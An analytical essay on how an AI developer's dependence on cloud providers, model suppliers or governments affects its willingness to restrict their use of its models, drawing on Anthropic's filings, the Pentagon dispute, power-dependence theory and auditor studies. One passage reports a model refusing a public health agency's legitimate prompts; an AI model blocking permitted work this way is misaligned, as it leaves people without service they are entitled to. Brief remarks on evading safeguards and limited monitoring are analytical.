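# How dependence on one cloud, model supplier or government affects an AI developer's willingness to restrict that partner

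## Who depends on whom, and what counts as a restriction

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) set terms for how others may use their models and products. Typical terms forbid designing weapons, running frauds or watching people without their consent. Most who accept these terms are customers the developer could lose without serious harm, but a few are partners it relies on: the cloud provider whose data centres run its models, the supplier whose model its product uses, or a government that both buys from it and regulates it. The developer's dependence on a partner is how much it would lose, and for how long, if that partner withdrew. A usage restriction is a limit on what the partner may do with the developer's models and products. The question is whether dependence makes a developer less willing to restrict a partner.

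Suppose a developer called Larkspur forbids anyone to use its model to follow people through camera footage, phone records or online posts without their consent. One of Larkspur's partners wants to use the model for this kind of surveillance. What Larkspur stands to lose by enforcing its rule depends on who the partner is.

### What each partner provides and could take away

Suppose first that the partner is a cloud provider, which rents out computing power and wants to sell police forces a tracking service built on Larkspur's model. Such a company may also be the developer's investor and distributor. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the providers sold computing to the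 developers at a discount, invested in them in return for equity and a share of revenue, and offered the developers' models to their own cloud customers. Some agreements also gave the provider consultation rights or exclusivity. The developers agreed to spend much of the invested money on the investor's own cloud.

The cloud providers' role in selling models has become as important as the machines they supply. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports, from the filing Anthropic made before its planned share sale, that the three clouds brought in 48% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. The provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest; Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates the fee at about 16 cents per dollar in 2025. A provider at odds with Larkspur could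 therefore allot it less capacity, decline to invest again, or steer customers towards its own model. Anthropic tells investors that its reliance on a few partners could "adversely affect our access to compute". Such filings list whatever might go wrong, so the warning is evidence that the risk exists but doesn't show that a provider has ever limited Anthropic's access.

Developers need so much computing because they use it both to train a model and to run it. Training, in which the developer adjusts the model on vast amounts of data, occupies large numbers of chips for long periods. Running the model to answer users is called inference, and each question requires additional computing. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Anthropic's Claude models ran on a million Amazon chips in three states. Most of the chips served users,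 but Anthropic used some of them for training in the evening and paused the training by day, when demand rose.

Computing costs can exceed a developer's revenue. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes Wall Street Journal figures that put Anthropic's spending on computing at $7.3 billion in 2025, against revenue of $4.6 billion, and higher still in the first half of 2026 alone. A rougher calculation by another newsletter, capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, is that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. A developer that wanted to stop renting computing would have to find sites, electricity and scarce chips well before it had the revenue to pay for them. Developers also have few cloud providers to choose from. Luitse (2024), in *Platform power in AI*, cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 68% of the world's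 cloud market, and argues that their tightly integrated services draw developers into arrangements that are hard to leave.

Now suppose that Larkspur has no model of its own. It sells an application for searching records that runs on another company's model, and that company wants to use the application for surveillance. *Big AI* (van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, 2024) describes the industry as a stack with infrastructure at the bottom, models above it and applications on top. Larkspur is at the top, and its model supplier could raise the price, limit the number of requests, retire the version Larkspur built on or cut off access altogether. A company can depend on its suppliers and still have power over its customers. Anthropic rents its computing from the clouds, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) that most of its revenue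 came from selling access to its models, including to companies that put them inside their own products. *Big AI* also shows that the big cloud companies sell all three layers, so Larkspur's cloud provider and model supplier may be the same firm.

A government provides contracts and permits, and it also has a power to compel that no private partner has. The contracts can be small compared with the cloud business. In 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Permits take longer to replace. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it could support classified projects. If Larkspur's partner is a security agency, the agency might bar other contractors from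 using Larkspur's products, or invoke a law that forces Larkspur to supply it. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both kinds of measures in February 2026.

Partners also have something to lose. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and counts on at least $110 billion in spending from it through 2036, the Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic's complaint cites press reports that Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified systems. When a break would hurt both sides, they depend on each other, and Larkspur has some leverage when it refuses.

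### Four forms of restriction

Larkspur can put its ban on surveillance in a published policy, a contract clause, a technical safeguard or the model's training, and this choice determines who can enforce the ban.

A published policy is the easiest restriction for a developer to adopt. Larkspur posts a list of forbidden uses, requires users to accept it as a condition of access, and closes the accounts of those who break it. Anthropic says in its complaint that its own policy prohibits, among other things, surveillance of people without their consent. Larkspur wrote its policy without needing anyone's agreement, and can change it the same way as soon as a partner objects.

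A contract clause binds one named partner, and neither side can change it without the other's consent. Either side can sue or end the agreement if it can show a breach. The clause may be looser than the developer's public policy. For example, Anthropic has a government addendum that permits the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which its terms for civilian users would not allow. The loosest clause is an "any lawful use" term, which lets a government use the system for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's own policy forbids. If Larkspur signs one, its ban on surveillance will apply to that government only where the law already contains the same ban.

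Technical safeguards are software around the model. Classifiers sort requests into acceptable and suspect, and monitoring flags patterns of misuse. Whoever operates the software enforces the rule, and can do so within seconds. These safeguards provide only partial protection. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic concedes in its filing that people may get around its safeguards and that its checks on customers vary by sales channel. Anthropic also says that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against about 30 targets, and that a few of the intrusions had succeeded.

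A developer can build a restriction into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Larkspur's model would decline to assemble a stranger's movements from phone records wherever it ran, even if nobody monitored its use. But a model responds only to the request it receives, so it can refuse legitimate users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to lift the block. The developer can also train a more compliant version for a favoured customer. Anthropic did so openly with Claude Gov, its line for national security agencies, which refuses less often than the civilian models. A partner that holds a full copy of the model, and has the skill and permission to retrain it, could weaken the refusals itself.

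### When the model runs on the partner's machines

When Larkspur hosts its model on its own servers, it can run its classifiers, investigate suspicious accounts and close them. It gives up much of that control to the partner once the partner hosts the model.

Amazon's Bedrock service, through which cloud customers use models from many developers, is an example. According to *Data protection*, a technical documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Amazon copies each developer's model into accounts that Amazon owns and runs. The developer has no access to those accounts and can't see the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers. Amazon may keep data and check it for abuse itself. That may be enough when an ordinary customer breaks Larkspur's rule. But if the cloud provider itself wants the surveillance service, Larkspur would be relying on the provider to report its own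 breach.

A developer can negotiate for more access to data about how customers use its models on a partner's cloud. AWS's *Data retention* lists two Anthropic models from 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that customers can use only if they let Amazon share their prompts and the answers with Anthropic, which may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Customers with strict confidentiality rules can apply for an exemption, which Amazon and Anthropic decide on together. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 don't have this condition. What a developer can see on a partner's cloud therefore depends partly on the terms of sale. Requiring more access can hurt the developer's business, and thezvi counts the data requirement among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter.

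Developers have the least control over their models on classified government systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined each of the protections on Claude in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model after delivering it. The court called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also denied having any "kill switch" in a filing in a parallel case. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the Pentagon had accused it of being able to sabotage military systems, but the government offered no evidence to the contrary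 in the California case.

If Larkspur's partner is an agency with a system of this kind, the ban on surveillance depends on the agency's word, on whatever refusals remain in the model, and on Larkspur's control over the next version. Claude models, for example, do not update themselves as ordinary software does; Anthropic has to train and deliver a replacement. A developer in that position can decline to supply the next version, although it cannot stop what the partner does with the current one.

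### Right, ability and willingness

People arguing about these cases often fail to distinguish between Larkspur's right, ability and willingness to restrict its partner.

The right comes from law and contract. Ordinarily, a seller may attach conditions, and a buyer who rejects them may go elsewhere. Even while ruling largely for Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon was free to pick another AI vendor. A government can argue that the right should be narrow when it is the buyer, because legislators and courts already decide which surveillance is lawful, officials answer to them, and a company that adds its own ban substitutes its judgment for theirs. That is a serious objection to Larkspur's rule, but it doesn't affect whether Larkspur could enforce the rule or would be willing to try.

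A developer's ability to restrict a partner depends on the tools and information it has. Anthropic had a contractual limit on the Pentagon's use of Claude and no means of seeing a breach, so it had the right to restrict that use but little ability to do so. In the episode at the disease-control agency, by contrast, the model blocked a public body although the developer had no wish to block it.

Willingness is whether the developer will accept the losses that come with saying no, and it is the hardest of these to observe. Anthropic stated in February 2026 that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If its figure is right, Anthropic was willing to give up substantial revenue for a restriction. But the firms were customers that neither supplied its computing nor held legal power over it, and Anthropic presented the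 step as a defence of America's lead in AI, a cause the US government shares. The example therefore does not show whether Anthropic would refuse a partner such as Amazon or the Pentagon.

Suppose the partner goes ahead with surveillance and Larkspur does nothing. An outsider cannot tell from this whether Larkspur was unwilling to intervene, had signed away its right to do so, or did not know. Dependence could also explain the last two, since a developer that badly needs a partner may accept looser terms and agree to run its model where it cannot monitor its use. Larkspur's decisions about whether to sign a contract, renew one or supply its next model are clearer evidence of its willingness. It can refuse any of these without seeing how the partner uses the model, and it knows what the partner could withdraw in return.

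## How dependence is defined and measured

To test whether dependence makes a developer less willing to restrict a partner, we need a way to measure how dependent the developer is. Sociologists defined dependence long before AI companies existed, and Anthropic's filings for its share sale contain enough figures to try applying their definition.

### Power as the other party's dependence

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so he treated power as a property of a relationship. In his account, A depends on B more the more A wants something that B can grant or withhold, and less the more easily A can get it elsewhere. The cost of getting it elsewhere counts as well. He then defined B's power over A as the amount of resistance on A's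 part that B could overcome, and set the two equal:

Pba = Dab

Here Pba is B's power over A, and Dab is A's dependence on B. B usually wants something from A too, so a second equation also holds, with A and B swapped.

Suppose Larkspur, an AI developer, rents all its computing from one cloud provider and would need a year to find as much elsewhere. The provider then has a great deal of power over Larkspur. It would have almost none if three rivals had idle machines at the same price.

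Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when B demands something A would rather not do. A provider that has never asked Larkspur to relax a rule may therefore still be able to make it do so. B can also use its power over A in matters outside their business together. In Emerson's example, a person can draw someone who depends on them for love and respect into crime. Similarly, a provider could use Larkspur's need for chips to win a concession on surveillance.

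Emerson listed four ways to correct an imbalance. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger one provides, or find it elsewhere. It can also make the stronger party want more from it, or join with others so that the stronger party has nowhere else to turn. The weaker party may instead change its own values until it no longer minds the stronger party's demands, which Emerson called cost reduction. For example, an AI developer that stopped seeing surveillance as its concern would feel no pressure from its provider. It would still be just as vulnerable to the next demand, so a lack of conflict is poor evidence of independence.

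*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) took a similar approach to organisations, and used American defence contractors as a case study of control by government. AcaWiki's summary of the book gives three conditions that determine dependence: the importance of the resource, the concentration of control over it, and discretion over who gets it. Importance and concentration correspond roughly to Emerson's two factors, since a company has few alternatives when few others control what it needs, but discretion is an addition. A provider has less discretion if it has contracted to deliver a fixed amount of computing than if it allots capacity from week to week, and an official has less if they must license every qualified applicant than if they may refuse without giving a reason.

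Neither account provides a unit of measurement. Emerson left how his two factors combine as an empirical question and thought no single measure would suit every case. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) cites Pfeffer himself as saying that the theory amounted to little more than an "appealing metaphor". That is a fair warning against expecting the equation to yield a number. The equation still gives a test for any proposed measure, which should provide information about importance, alternatives or discretion.

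### What dependence is easily confused with

Market concentration describes a whole market, so it doesn't measure how much one developer depends on one supplier. Three companies dominate the cloud market, but a small developer that can run its model on any of them doesn't depend on a particular one. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket maker SpaceX. That is more than the minimum Anthropic owes Amazon, even though SpaceXAI is not one of the three big clouds. Anyone who judged Anthropic's dependence from cloud market shares would overlook one of its largest suppliers.

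Exclusivity, a promise to deal with only one partner, does not always create dependence, and a party can depend heavily on another without it. Larkspur might give a reseller the sole right to sell its model in a small country and be little affected if the reseller closed. When Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, the Pentagon depended on Anthropic for as long as it would take to get another model through vetting, regardless of whether its contract allowed rivals.

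Lock-in means that leaving is expensive, usually because of earlier choices. It is the easiest of these to mistake for dependence. Minimum commitments show the difference. Anthropic must pay Amazon the $110 billion it has committed even if it leaves the machines idle, so leaving would be very expensive. But Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the provider delivers capacity. If Amazon withdrew, Anthropic would presumably stop paying for machines it no longer received, and its loss would depend on how soon it could find others. The $110 billion is therefore a better measure of what leaving would cost Anthropic than of the harm Amazon could do to Anthropic by leaving.

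Two parties are mutually dependent when both of Emerson's equations have large values. He called the difference between the two parties' power the power advantage, and argued that a difference of zero does not cancel power, since each party can still exert strong control over the other. Amazon holds roughly 9% of Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that some investors favoured a valuation of about $1.5 trillion in early November. At that valuation, the stake would be worth some $135 billion, so Amazon has good reason to keep Anthropic healthy. Amazon's shares also rose 4% on the day Anthropic disclosed its full spending commitments, although CNA gives no cause for the rise. The case is hard because the two companies' potential losses differ in kind. Amazon could write off its stake and keep operating, while Anthropic would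 have to replace a large part of its computing at once.

### Revenue and customers

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. Anthropic amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results and filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, so some of the early November totals may have changed.

The simplest measure of dependence is a partner's share of revenue. Anthropic's channel revenue, which comes through the three clouds, was 11% of its total in 2023. It reached 48%, or about $7.8 billion, in the first half of 2026. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) gives the same 48% for the nine months to September. Most of the increase had happened by 2025, when Amazon and Google alone accounted for 47%, according to Reuters.

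These percentages overstate what any one provider could take away, because they combine several companies and because a customer who can no longer buy Claude through Amazon might buy it from Google or directly from Anthropic. It is unknown how many would switch, and part of the channel's appeal is that customers already have accounts with the cloud provider. The channel has also become expensive. Hindustan Times reports that fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. That increase would equal about 35 cents per dollar of the $7.8 billion in cloud sales, more than twice the rate Reuters estimated for 2025, though the comparison is inexact because the fees also cover partners other than the clouds.

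Dependence can also be measured by the share of revenue that comes from a company's largest customers, but the result depends on who counts as a customer. Two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, ITPro reports. In the first nine months of 2026, the top five together made up about a quarter, and none exceeded 10%. By this measure, Anthropic was becoming less dependent on any single customer. But if Amazon and Google together handled 47% of sales in 2025, at least one of them must have handled more than 23%, about double the share of the largest customer. Anthropic must therefore be counting the companies that use Claude as its customers, not the clouds that bill them, so its customer figures leave out the partners with the most influence over its sales.

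### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

The equivalent measure for suppliers is each one's share of the computing that Anthropic uses. The published figures cover what Anthropic has promised to pay, which is a rough substitute. In October, Anthropic's minimum commitments were $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November amendment raised Google's minimum to $121.3 billion. That gives Google 44% of the total promised to the three clouds, Amazon 40% and Microsoft 16%. If SpaceXAI's contract is included at its full value, each supplier has less than a third.

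Anthropic has called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider", yet it has promised more money to Google than to Amazon, and over a shorter period. Google also designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip that Anthropic can obtain through other providers. Measuring dependence by who designs the chips, rather than by cloud contracts, would make Google look even more important.

Press totals for all of Anthropic's commitments ran from about $600 billion to $800 billion after the October filing. They differ mainly in which contracts they include. Adding up the amounts that Hindustan Times lists, together with the figure for two smaller clouds that thezvi quotes from the Wall Street Journal, reproduces most of them:

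| Contracts added | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums | $269.4 billion | $269.4 billion |
| SpaceXAI computing | up to $120.5 billion | $389.9 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda, smaller clouds | up to $86 billion | about $476 billion |
| Broadcom equipment leases | $161.2 billion | about $637 billion |
| Further TPU capacity, Anthropic's estimate | $125–150 billion | about $762–787 billion |

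Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, gives at least $475 billion for cloud purchases, which matches the third row, and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives $637 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, give the highest total, up to $807 billion, which is about $20 billion more than the contracts in the table can account for. Only the first row consists entirely of money Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. For example, Muppidi and Hirsch note that Anthropic can cancel a SpaceX lease from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

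On 2 November, Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, "substantially all" of it for computing and infrastructure. This is larger than the press totals even though it excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed sum, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Those payments appear to be an updated version of the TPU estimate included in the higher press totals. About $213.8 billion of the official total is conditional or can be terminated, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investment firm's newsletter. Excluding that amount leaves about $682 billion.

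The payments due soon are a better measure of dependence than a total that stretches to 2045. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* puts them at $69.8 billion for the 12 months after September 2026. That is more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, since revenue of almost $17 billion a quarter comes to about $68 billion. Kahn reports that Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future sales in June, and that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A developer in this position would find it hard to lose a sales channel that brings in nearly half its revenue. But Anthropic also held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). That would cover almost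 two years of payments at the coming year's rate, long enough to survive a dispute if Anthropic could find replacement computing capacity.

### Time to replace a partner

How quickly a company can replace a partner matters more than most of the sums above, but companies disclose little about it. Anthropic tells investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming", but does not say how many months it would take. Its third-quarter results show that it bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year agreements. That expense was a main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic could get extra capacity at short notice, but at a high price, and it might not have been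 able to get enough to replace Google or Amazon.

PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies for investors, calculated that an emergency move off SpaceX's machines would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. It also noted that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, SpaceX has wide discretion over a resource that Anthropic needs. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. The estimated cost is less than a tenth of Anthropic's cash, so the 90-day notice period could constrain Anthropic more than the expense.

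Anthropic's use of several kinds of chips shortens the time it would need to switch clouds. CNN Chile reports that it uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and assigns work among them as a single pool. A chip shortage would lengthen that time, and switching does not help a developer if every cloud is waiting for the same factories. Anthropic says that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand for chips.

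Companies that build on someone else's model rarely publish figures of this kind, so researchers have to ask them. The automation company Zapier polled 500 US executives, and 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day, ITPro reports. These answers are guesses by people who mostly haven't been through this, but they address the right question, which is what would happen if the partner left.

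### Ownership

A partner's shareholding is easy to find but can be a misleading guide to its influence. Amazon holds 9% of Anthropic and notes that could convert into another 11%, although an agreement limits its stake to 12% unless Amazon waives the limit. Google has at least 6.6%, with a similar limit of 14.99%. Holdings of that size would bring influence over the board in most companies, but Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners, and thezvi names Google and Amazon among them.

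The investors' leverage over Anthropic therefore comes mostly from money they have not yet provided. Amazon has committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions, and Google $20 billion more, tied to performance targets. The press accounts do not describe the terms that determine whether either company could use those conditions to object to a usage restriction. The combined $35 billion is about a quarter of the cash Anthropic already has, so losing it would harm Anthropic less than losing the computing power the two companies supply.

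### A small contract and a large exposure

All these measures concern what a partner itself buys, sells or owns, so they can make a government look unimportant. In February 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open dispute, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at about $14 billion. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year. National Law Review explains that Anthropic's registration statement calculates it by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times the monthly subscription fees. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million of its 2025 agreement in one year, it would have contributed only about 1.4% of that revenue. The audited and interim accounts are consistent with revenue on this scale. First-quarter revenue for 2026 works out at $4.7 billion, or $19 billion a year, and the company was growing rapidly throughout.

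The Pentagon's share of Anthropic's revenue was small enough that the company could easily afford to lose it as a customer. But neither revenue share nor contract value measures the risk that a government will harm a developer by legal order. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic received an order to block foreign nationals from its most capable models, and the only way to comply in time was to switch them off for everyone, according to Jan Karstens, a software executive whom ITPro interviewed.

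A government can also put pressure on a developer through third parties. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If the Pentagon made its contractors choose between its business and Anthropic's, Anthropic could lose all its sales through the three clouds, which made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. That is more than thirty times the Pentagon's own share of revenue, and it excludes sales to other contractors that buy from Anthropic directly, as well as the computing that the clouds supply to Anthropic. The 48% is an upper limit on lost cloud sales rather than a forecast, because contractors might keep their defence work separate, a court might narrow the order, and the disruption would hurt the Pentagon too.

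A better estimate of exposure would add up the revenue from every customer that also needs the government's goodwill, then do the same for suppliers. Outsiders cannot calculate this for Anthropic because the company does not name the five customers that provide a quarter of its revenue.

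## Does dependence make a company less willing to refuse?

A developer that would lose a great deal if a partner left may still refuse what the partner wants. The argument that dependence makes it less willing to refuse has four steps:

1. The partner can impose a loss on the developer.
2. The developer expects that the partner might do so in response to a restriction.
3. The expected loss is greater than what the restriction is worth to the developer.
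4. The developer therefore drops the restriction or never proposes it.

The argument can fail at any step. A partner may be able to hurt a developer but have no reason to, or the developer may expect to be hurt and still think the rule is worth keeping. There are too few large AI developers to settle the question by counting cases. But auditors and newspapers also have to displease companies that pay them, and researchers have measured how often they do.

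### Putting a price on refusal

The four steps can be expressed as an inequality. A developer restricts a partner only if

V > p × L

Here V is what the restriction is worth to the developer, p is the chance that the partner retaliates (penalizes the developer for the restriction), and L is the developer's loss if that happens. V includes every reason for keeping the restriction: the lawsuits it prevents, the customers and employees who would leave if the developer dropped it, and how much the developer's leaders value it for its own sake.

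Suppose Larkspur earns $10 billion a year, 40% of it through one cloud provider, and the provider wants to sell the surveillance service that Larkspur's rules forbid. Larkspur's margin on these sales is 50%, meaning that it keeps half of each dollar after the costs that would disappear along with the sale. If the provider stopped offering the model, Larkspur would need nine months to replace the business. Its loss would be

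L = $10 billion × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.75 = $1.5 billion

If Larkspur puts the chance of retaliation at 0.3, the expected loss is $450 million, and it will keep its ban only if the ban is worth more than that. If the provider's share of sales were half as large, the expected loss would fall to $225 million. Larkspur would then keep a ban worth $300 million that it would have dropped when the expected loss was $450 million. Halving the replacement time would have the same effect, because the loss is proportional to both.

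The estimate of L could be too high or too low. It assumes that Larkspur loses all these sales for nine months and then recovers them at once. If customers came back at a steady rate over that period, the loss would be half as large. But the estimate also leaves out the loss of computing. If the provider withdrew its machines too, Larkspur couldn't serve even customers who had never dealt with the provider. For a government partner, L has to cover Larkspur's whole exposure, not just the contract.

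Executives rarely work out such a sum, but the argument still holds if they become more cautious as the possible loss grows. Dependence would then make a developer more likely to give way, but not on every rule. A developer might value a ban on helping to build biological weapons more than the company itself, so no partner's business would be reason enough to drop it. The rules most at risk are those that matter only moderately to the developer but a great deal to the partner.

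### Hold-up

When Larkspur signed with its provider, it had little to fear because other clouds wanted its business. It could later face what economists call a hold-up, in which one party makes an investment that would be worth much less outside the relationship, and the other party then demands better terms.

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate the problem with the example of a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, a second publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for it, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The first publisher can then break the agreement and offer slightly more than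 $3,500. The owner does best to accept, because the cost of the press has to be paid either way. The publisher saves almost $2,000 a day, and could have saved up to $3,000 if there had been no second publisher.

The publisher doesn't need a monopoly to do this, and many publishers could have bid for the press before the owner installed it. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) describes how competition among many bidders turns into dealings between a few once the parties have invested in assets that would lose value if used elsewhere. Some of these investments are obvious from the start, while others build up over time, such as when employees learn skills that are useful only with one partner. Larkspur's engineers might spend two years adapting its software to the provider's chips while its customers get used to buying through the provider's marketplace. By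 then, rival clouds could no longer offer Larkspur an equally good deal.

These economists wrote mainly about prices, but a partner can also use a hold-up to remove a usage restriction. If staying with its provider is worth $300 million a year more to Larkspur than its best alternative, Larkspur would give up at most that much to keep the provider. By threatening to leave, the provider could make Larkspur drop a rule it values at $200 million a year, but not one it values at $400 million. This is the same inequality with p equal to 1, because retaliation is assumed to be certain.

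A contract gives only partial protection. Klein and colleagues point out that nobody can write down every contingency, and that going to court is slow and expensive. A press owner who threatens to remove the press may be breaking the law, but the newspaper can't stop publishing while it waits for a judge. Williamson thinks that most people keep their word most of the time, and that trouble comes when something unforeseen raises the stakes. This can happen when a cloud contract has no terms on police surveillance because nobody thought of it when the contract was written.

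There is some evidence that companies anticipate hold-ups. Klein and colleagues observe that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not, because books are less urgent and can be printed anywhere in the country. Magazines fall in between and tend to use long-term printing contracts. This pattern supports the first two steps of the argument, that partners can impose losses and that companies expect them to. Williamson reports that researchers had run more than 800 tests of his theory by 2006 and that the results broadly supported it, though he is hardly a neutral judge. The theory's main predictions also concern which things a company makes itself and which it buys, so these results don't establish that dependent companies give in to their partners. For example, a newspaper may buy a press because it fears its printer, even if it has never changed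 an article to please that printer.

### Concessions that leave no record

If Larkspur expects the provider to retaliate, it may never propose the ban. The provider then doesn't need to threaten anyone, so a journalist or court looking for evidence of pressure would find none. Even Larkspur's managers might not think of not proposing the ban as a concession.

Judging a partner by how often it has retaliated is misleading, since its record may be clean only because no developer has dared to restrict it. Suppose 100 developers each consider restricting their main partner, and 60 decide that it is too risky. Of the 40 that go ahead, 4 suffer retaliation, a rate of 10%. But those 40 probably went ahead because their partners seemed tolerant. If half of the other 60 would also have suffered retaliation, the rate would have been 34% had all 100 gone ahead.

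To detect this kind of self-restraint, researchers need a list of occasions when a company had reason to refuse, drawn from a source other than the company. Auditing provides one, because investors can see from a client's accounts that it is in trouble, even if the auditor doesn't say so. Car recalls provide another, because they are public even if a newspaper ignores them.

### Auditors and their important clients

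Companies choose and pay the auditors who judge their accounts. If an auditor has substantial doubt that a client will survive another year, it is supposed to issue a going-concern report, which warns investors. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) cites earlier research showing that clients who receive such a report are more likely to change auditors. An auditor that refuses to give a struggling client a clean report therefore risks losing that client's fees.

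DeAngelo (1981) argued in *Auditor size and audit quality* that an auditor's other clients affect whether it will favour one client to avoid losing it. An auditor caught doing so may lose others, who were paying for its reputation. Suppose each client brings in $1 million of profit a year and a strict report would certainly drive the client away. A lenient report has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed, and exposure would make all the other clients leave. An auditor with 50 clients would risk an expected loss of $4.9 million (0.1 × $49 million) to keep $1 million, so it would do better financially by being strict. An auditor with two clients would risk an expected loss of only $100,000, so it would do better by being lenient. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms are more independent because they rely less on any one client.

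In the inequality, the other clients are part of V. They give the auditor a financial reason to refuse even if it has no principles.

Reynolds and Francis looked at local offices to test whether dependence makes auditors lenient. Each Big Five accounting firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of the sales the firm audited nationwide, so no client mattered much to a whole firm. Within the office that signed the report, the average client's share was about 8%, and losing a large one could mean job cuts and lower pay for the partners. They collected data on 6,747 US companies for the 1996 financial year, audited by 499 offices, and picked out 2,439 that were losing money or running short of cash. Auditors issued going-concern reports for 224 of these, or 9.2%.

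Important clients received slightly more warnings than other clients in similar financial condition. If dependence made auditors lenient, they should have received fewer. The coefficient on a client's share of its audit office's business was 1.18, so a share ten percentage points larger raised the odds of a warning by about 13%. That would raise a company's chance of a warning from 9.2% to roughly 10.2%. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06), so it is weak evidence that auditors are stricter with important clients, but better evidence against the claim that they are much more lenient.

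Reynolds and Francis found a clearer effect in a second test, on accruals. These are accounting entries for income and costs where cash has not yet changed hands, and managers can use them to make profits look better or worse. Reynolds and Francis estimated each company's expected accruals from its industry, sales growth and equipment, and treated the rest as a sign of how much discretion the auditor had allowed. Across 4,952 companies, this discretionary part averaged 8.7% of assets. It was about 0.4 percentage points lower for a client whose share of its audit office was ten percentage points larger. Discretionary accruals also varied by a third less among clients with above-average influence on their office.

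Their explanation is that an important client also poses a greater risk to its auditor. They calculated that a lawsuit over a 10% fall in the value of General Motors could have claimed more than the yearly worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. Earlier research had also found that offices blamed for poor audits had trouble keeping and attracting clients. So an auditor has more to lose by displeasing a larger client, but it also loses more if it is caught favouring that client.

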